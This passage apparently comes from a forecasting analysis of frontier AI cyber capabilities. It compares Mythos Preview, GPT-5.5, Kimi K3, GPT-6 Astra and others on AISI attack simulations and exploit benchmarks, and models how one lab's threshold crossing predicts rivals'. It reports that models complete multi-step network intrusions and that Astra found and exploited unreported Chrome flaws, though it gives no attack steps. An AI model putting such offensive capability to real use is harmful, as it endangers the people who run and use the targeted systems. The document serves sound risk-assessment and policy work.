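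### GPT-5.5 crossed one cyber threshold but not another

The cyber cases are more useful because evaluators ran the same tests on models from different companies. One of these tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. AISI thought developers would likely produce more models with these capabilities.

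Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived the same month. AISI's May post reports that GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. This is the clearest case of a rival that already had the capability, because OpenAI must have done most of the training before that announcement and had almost no time to copy anything.

The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April failed Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, getting stuck on ordinary computer systems before it reached the industrial equipment. By May AISI had a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Every other model had failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower, according to Epoch AI.

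| Threshold | Mythos Preview (newer version) | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes The Last Ones at least once in 10 attempts | Yes (6) | Yes (3) | Yes (1) |
| Completes The Last Ones in at least 3 of 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Completes The Last Ones in at least half | Yes | No | No |
| Completes Cooling Tower at least once in 10 | Yes (3) | No (0) | Not tested in the July assessment |

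Whether OpenAI "also crossed" therefore depends on which row a regulator had chosen beforehand, and partly on chance. If every success rate was equally likely before the tests, there is a 95% probability that the newer Mythos Preview was better at Cooling Tower than GPT-5.5. But with only ten attempts, the test may have missed some ability that GPT-5.5 had.

The new checkpoint also showed how quickly a negative test result can go out of date. A conclusion in April that no Anthropic model could complete Cooling Tower would have become false within weeks, without any new model release.

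### Seven months ahead and three months ahead

The cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index allows a more direct comparison with the hierarchical model. Epoch AI built it in June 2026 from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The earlier estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 about 3 come from this index.

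If a forecaster had expected both models to be exactly on the trend, then with ρ = 0.5 and perfect tests, Mythos Preview's 7-month lead would have raised the forecast for GPT-5.5 to 3.5 months ahead of the trend. With a measurement error of 3 months, the forecast would have risen to 2.2 months ahead. GPT-5.5 was actually 3 months ahead, between the two forecasts.

The same numbers explain why GPT-5.5 managed one of AISI's two simulations, The Last Ones, and failed the other, Cooling Tower. Suppose The Last Ones requires a model 2 months ahead of the trend and Cooling Tower one 5 months ahead. With σ = 4 months, GPT-5.5 starts with a 31% chance of being capable of The Last Ones and an 11% chance for Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview's lead raises those chances to 67% and 33%, so a forecaster would have expected both results.

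This agreement is weak evidence. A 3-month lead for GPT-5.5 is only about 1.2 times as probable if ρ is 0.5 as if ρ is 0.2 or 0.8, so we can't tell a weak correlation from a strong one with one pair of models. Epoch AI also published its trend after both models had appeared. If either model influenced the fitted line, a forecaster working in March would have seen larger surprises than 7 and 3 months.

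The result also depends on which version of Mythos Preview is compared. The 7-month figure is for the version Anthropic gave partners on 7 April, but evaluators ran some benchmarks on an earlier internal checkpoint. That checkpoint's cyber ability was very close to GPT-5.5's, so using it, the two labs would seem to have beaten the trend by almost the same amount, which looks like a very strong correlation. With the April version, Anthropic beat the trend by more than twice as much as OpenAI did.

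Some people compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint and concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch AI adds that both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons. The gap became clear only when harder tests such as ExploitBench came out.

### Two scores of zero

CyScenarioBench, from the evaluation company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a complete multi-stage attack. The scores Epoch AI collected include 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%.

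Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0% reveals very little about the models Google was training in April 2026, although Google, like Meta, appeared to lack the capability Anthropic had. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% at the end of that year. Closed models began to succeed a few months later, so a zero is about what one would expect from any model of Gemini 3 Pro's age.

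Muse Spark is a better counterexample because it came out in the same spring as Mythos Preview. On the general ECI, it was 1.1 points behind Claude Opus 4.7, or about a month of progress. A forecaster using date and general capability would have expected Meta to be near the frontier in cyber too. Meta's score of zero shows that a comparable flagship can lack a capability that a rival has just demonstrated. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that the labs' scores were comparable, so differences in the test probably don't explain the result.

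Anthropic's own models also differ widely. Mythos 5 succeeded more than twice as often as Opus 4.8, and Irregular measured an average of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If that figure is comparable with the others, the OpenAI model would have been a better guide to Mythos 5's score than Opus 4.8. The extra update for a second run at the same lab should allow for such differences, particularly when the two models are from different product lines.

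### Whether Moonshot had the capability in April

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, the best in seven of ten attempts.

Moonshot's first full success came a little over three months after Anthropic's, but Moonshot was further behind in average progress. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The gap was larger still on ExploitBench, where UK AISI and CAISI found that leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

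Irregular's results are similarly mixed. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model in its tests with a confirmed success on CyScenarioBench. On FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real products, Kimi K3 made progress but completed nothing.

Moonshot probably had no finished model with the capability in April. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its training may well have been under way by then, which would make it the kind of unfinished run that the inference is meant to cover. A forecaster in April would have been right to give that run a reasonable chance of producing the capability. Nobody outside the company knows what the April checkpoints could do, or how much Moonshot changed its plans after seeing what Anthropic had achieved.

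With such delays, ordinary progress alone would produce many of the later crossings, so not every one counts as a success for the inference. The table shows a hypothetical rival's chance of having the capability, with and without an update for a 5-month margin at lab A (ρ = 0.5, perfect test). The rival's forecast is 3 months below the threshold, with σ = 4 months, and its models improve by one month each month.

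| When the rival's model is tested | No update | Updated for A's crossing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of A's crossing | 23% | 61% | 2.7 |
| Six months later | 77% | 98% | 1.3 |

If a rival had the capability when A crossed the threshold, that is fairly good evidence that the update was right. It is hardly evidence if the rival has the capability six months later, because a forecaster who ignored A's result would also have expected that.

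### Some rivals had part of the capability before the crossing

Mythos Preview became famous for finding flaws in software and for building attacks that exploit them, two skills that are easy to confuse. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a leap in building attacks, but the evidence of a leap in finding flaws is weaker.

The number of serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, which offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much money on the search. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

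The maintainers of curl, a free software library, had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

In March, a forecaster should have thought that several labs already had much of the capability to find flaws, so Anthropic's announcement should have changed that view little. The leap in building attacks was a surprise, and rivals took longer to match it. A regulator who treated "cyber capability" as a single threshold would have made the same update for both capabilities.

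### Moonshot's data cuts

Moonshot's next model shows that a developer can partly choose how dangerous a model becomes. Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the scores were:

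| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released in October | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the data cancelled about a quarter of the gain over Kimi K3, measured in log-odds. The rest remained, presumably because much of what makes a model good at programming also makes it good at hacking. Compute and release date can't predict whether a lab will remove such data. If lab A's model crosses the threshold and lab B has removed the relevant data, B's model is less likely to have the capability than its general strength would suggest. But Moonshot's cuts had far too small an effect to change the overall result.

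The table also includes a model that Moonshot never released. An outsider who tested only the released version would have underestimated what Moonshot had trained. An untested run at a careful company may therefore be more capable than any model the company sells.

By Moonshot's count, a second Chinese lab, DeepSeek, already had an open model that did better on this test than the released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who follows only companies' announcements of crossings would have missed this.

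### How cases get into the record

Evaluators don't pick models at random. Every model in AISI's April comparison on The Last Ones came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the test didn't measure the capabilities of any models Google, Meta or xAI had at the time. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its July comparison because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Testing only the rivals that look strongest makes rivals seem to follow a crossing more often than they do.

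Selective publication also biases the record. Suppose that rivals already have the capability in 40% of crossings, and that somebody publishes a comparison in 90% of those cases but only 45% of the others, because a failed test is less interesting. Rivals would then have the capability in 57% of published comparisons. The bias could also run the other way, since a company with a lone breakthrough has a strong incentive to advertise it.

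AISI also builds harder simulations once models start to solve the old ones, which puts each new threshold just above what models can do at the time. That placement alone means the first model to cross will often be the only one for a while.

Even without these biases, there are too few cases to estimate how often rivals have the same capability. The three biology declarations count as one case, and the two labs' cyber gains in spring 2026 count as another. If there had been three separate cases and rivals had the capability in all of them, the true rate could still be anywhere from 40% to 99% (a 95% interval, assuming all rates were equally likely beforehand).

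### GPT-6 Astra and the rivals nobody has tested

The most recent crossing, in cyber, is still unfolding. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave a precautionary statement about Astra and compared the situation to the company's approach to the biology threshold in June 2025. In cyber, though, firmer evidence came within weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September.

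A model meets the definition if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence included a test with 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on them, Astra discovered two more flaws that nobody had reported and used both in an attack.

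Apart from the set-up error, AISI's Zero Energy results from December support the finding. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to break into the network, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Both models count equally as crossings, so a simple pass hides the fact that the newer one is almost three times as fast. The newer model's success is weak confirmation that a crossing carries over to other runs at the same lab, because it is a successor to the model that had already crossed and was unlikely to lose the skill.

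Two results are available so far for other labs. AISI reported on 8 December that neither Claude Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro had completed its hardest range, presumably Zero Energy. Both results fit the earlier evidence. Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, well below the 59% that Irregular measured for GPT-6 Astra, and Kimi K3.1 Pro performs at about the level of Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 dates from June, and Anthropic has stronger models, so Mythos 5's failure is some evidence that Anthropic lacked the capability in early summer and much weaker evidence that it still lacked it in the autumn.

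Claude Opus 5.5 is the obvious model to test, since it tied with GPT-6 Astra on the ECI in October. As a rough prediction, the hierarchical model puts the chance that Opus 5.5 could also break into Zero Energy at 23% before the news that Astra did so and 46% after it, or 39% if the test is imprecise. These figures use the inputs of the main worked example.

Astra's results support a higher estimate. It succeeded in every completed run, so its margin was probably wide, though a test that a model always passes can't measure how wide. It also seems to have beaten expectations by a lot. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." On the other hand, Muse Spark failed completely at long attacks even though its general score was close to its rivals'.

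Anthropic no longer has a cyber threshold, so the answer may have to come from AISI's planned tests of other labs' models. A result for Opus 5.5 would be a better check on the inference than most of the cases so far, because the two models are close in date and general strength. A result for a model Anthropic releases next spring would be much less informative, because ordinary progress could explain a success by then.
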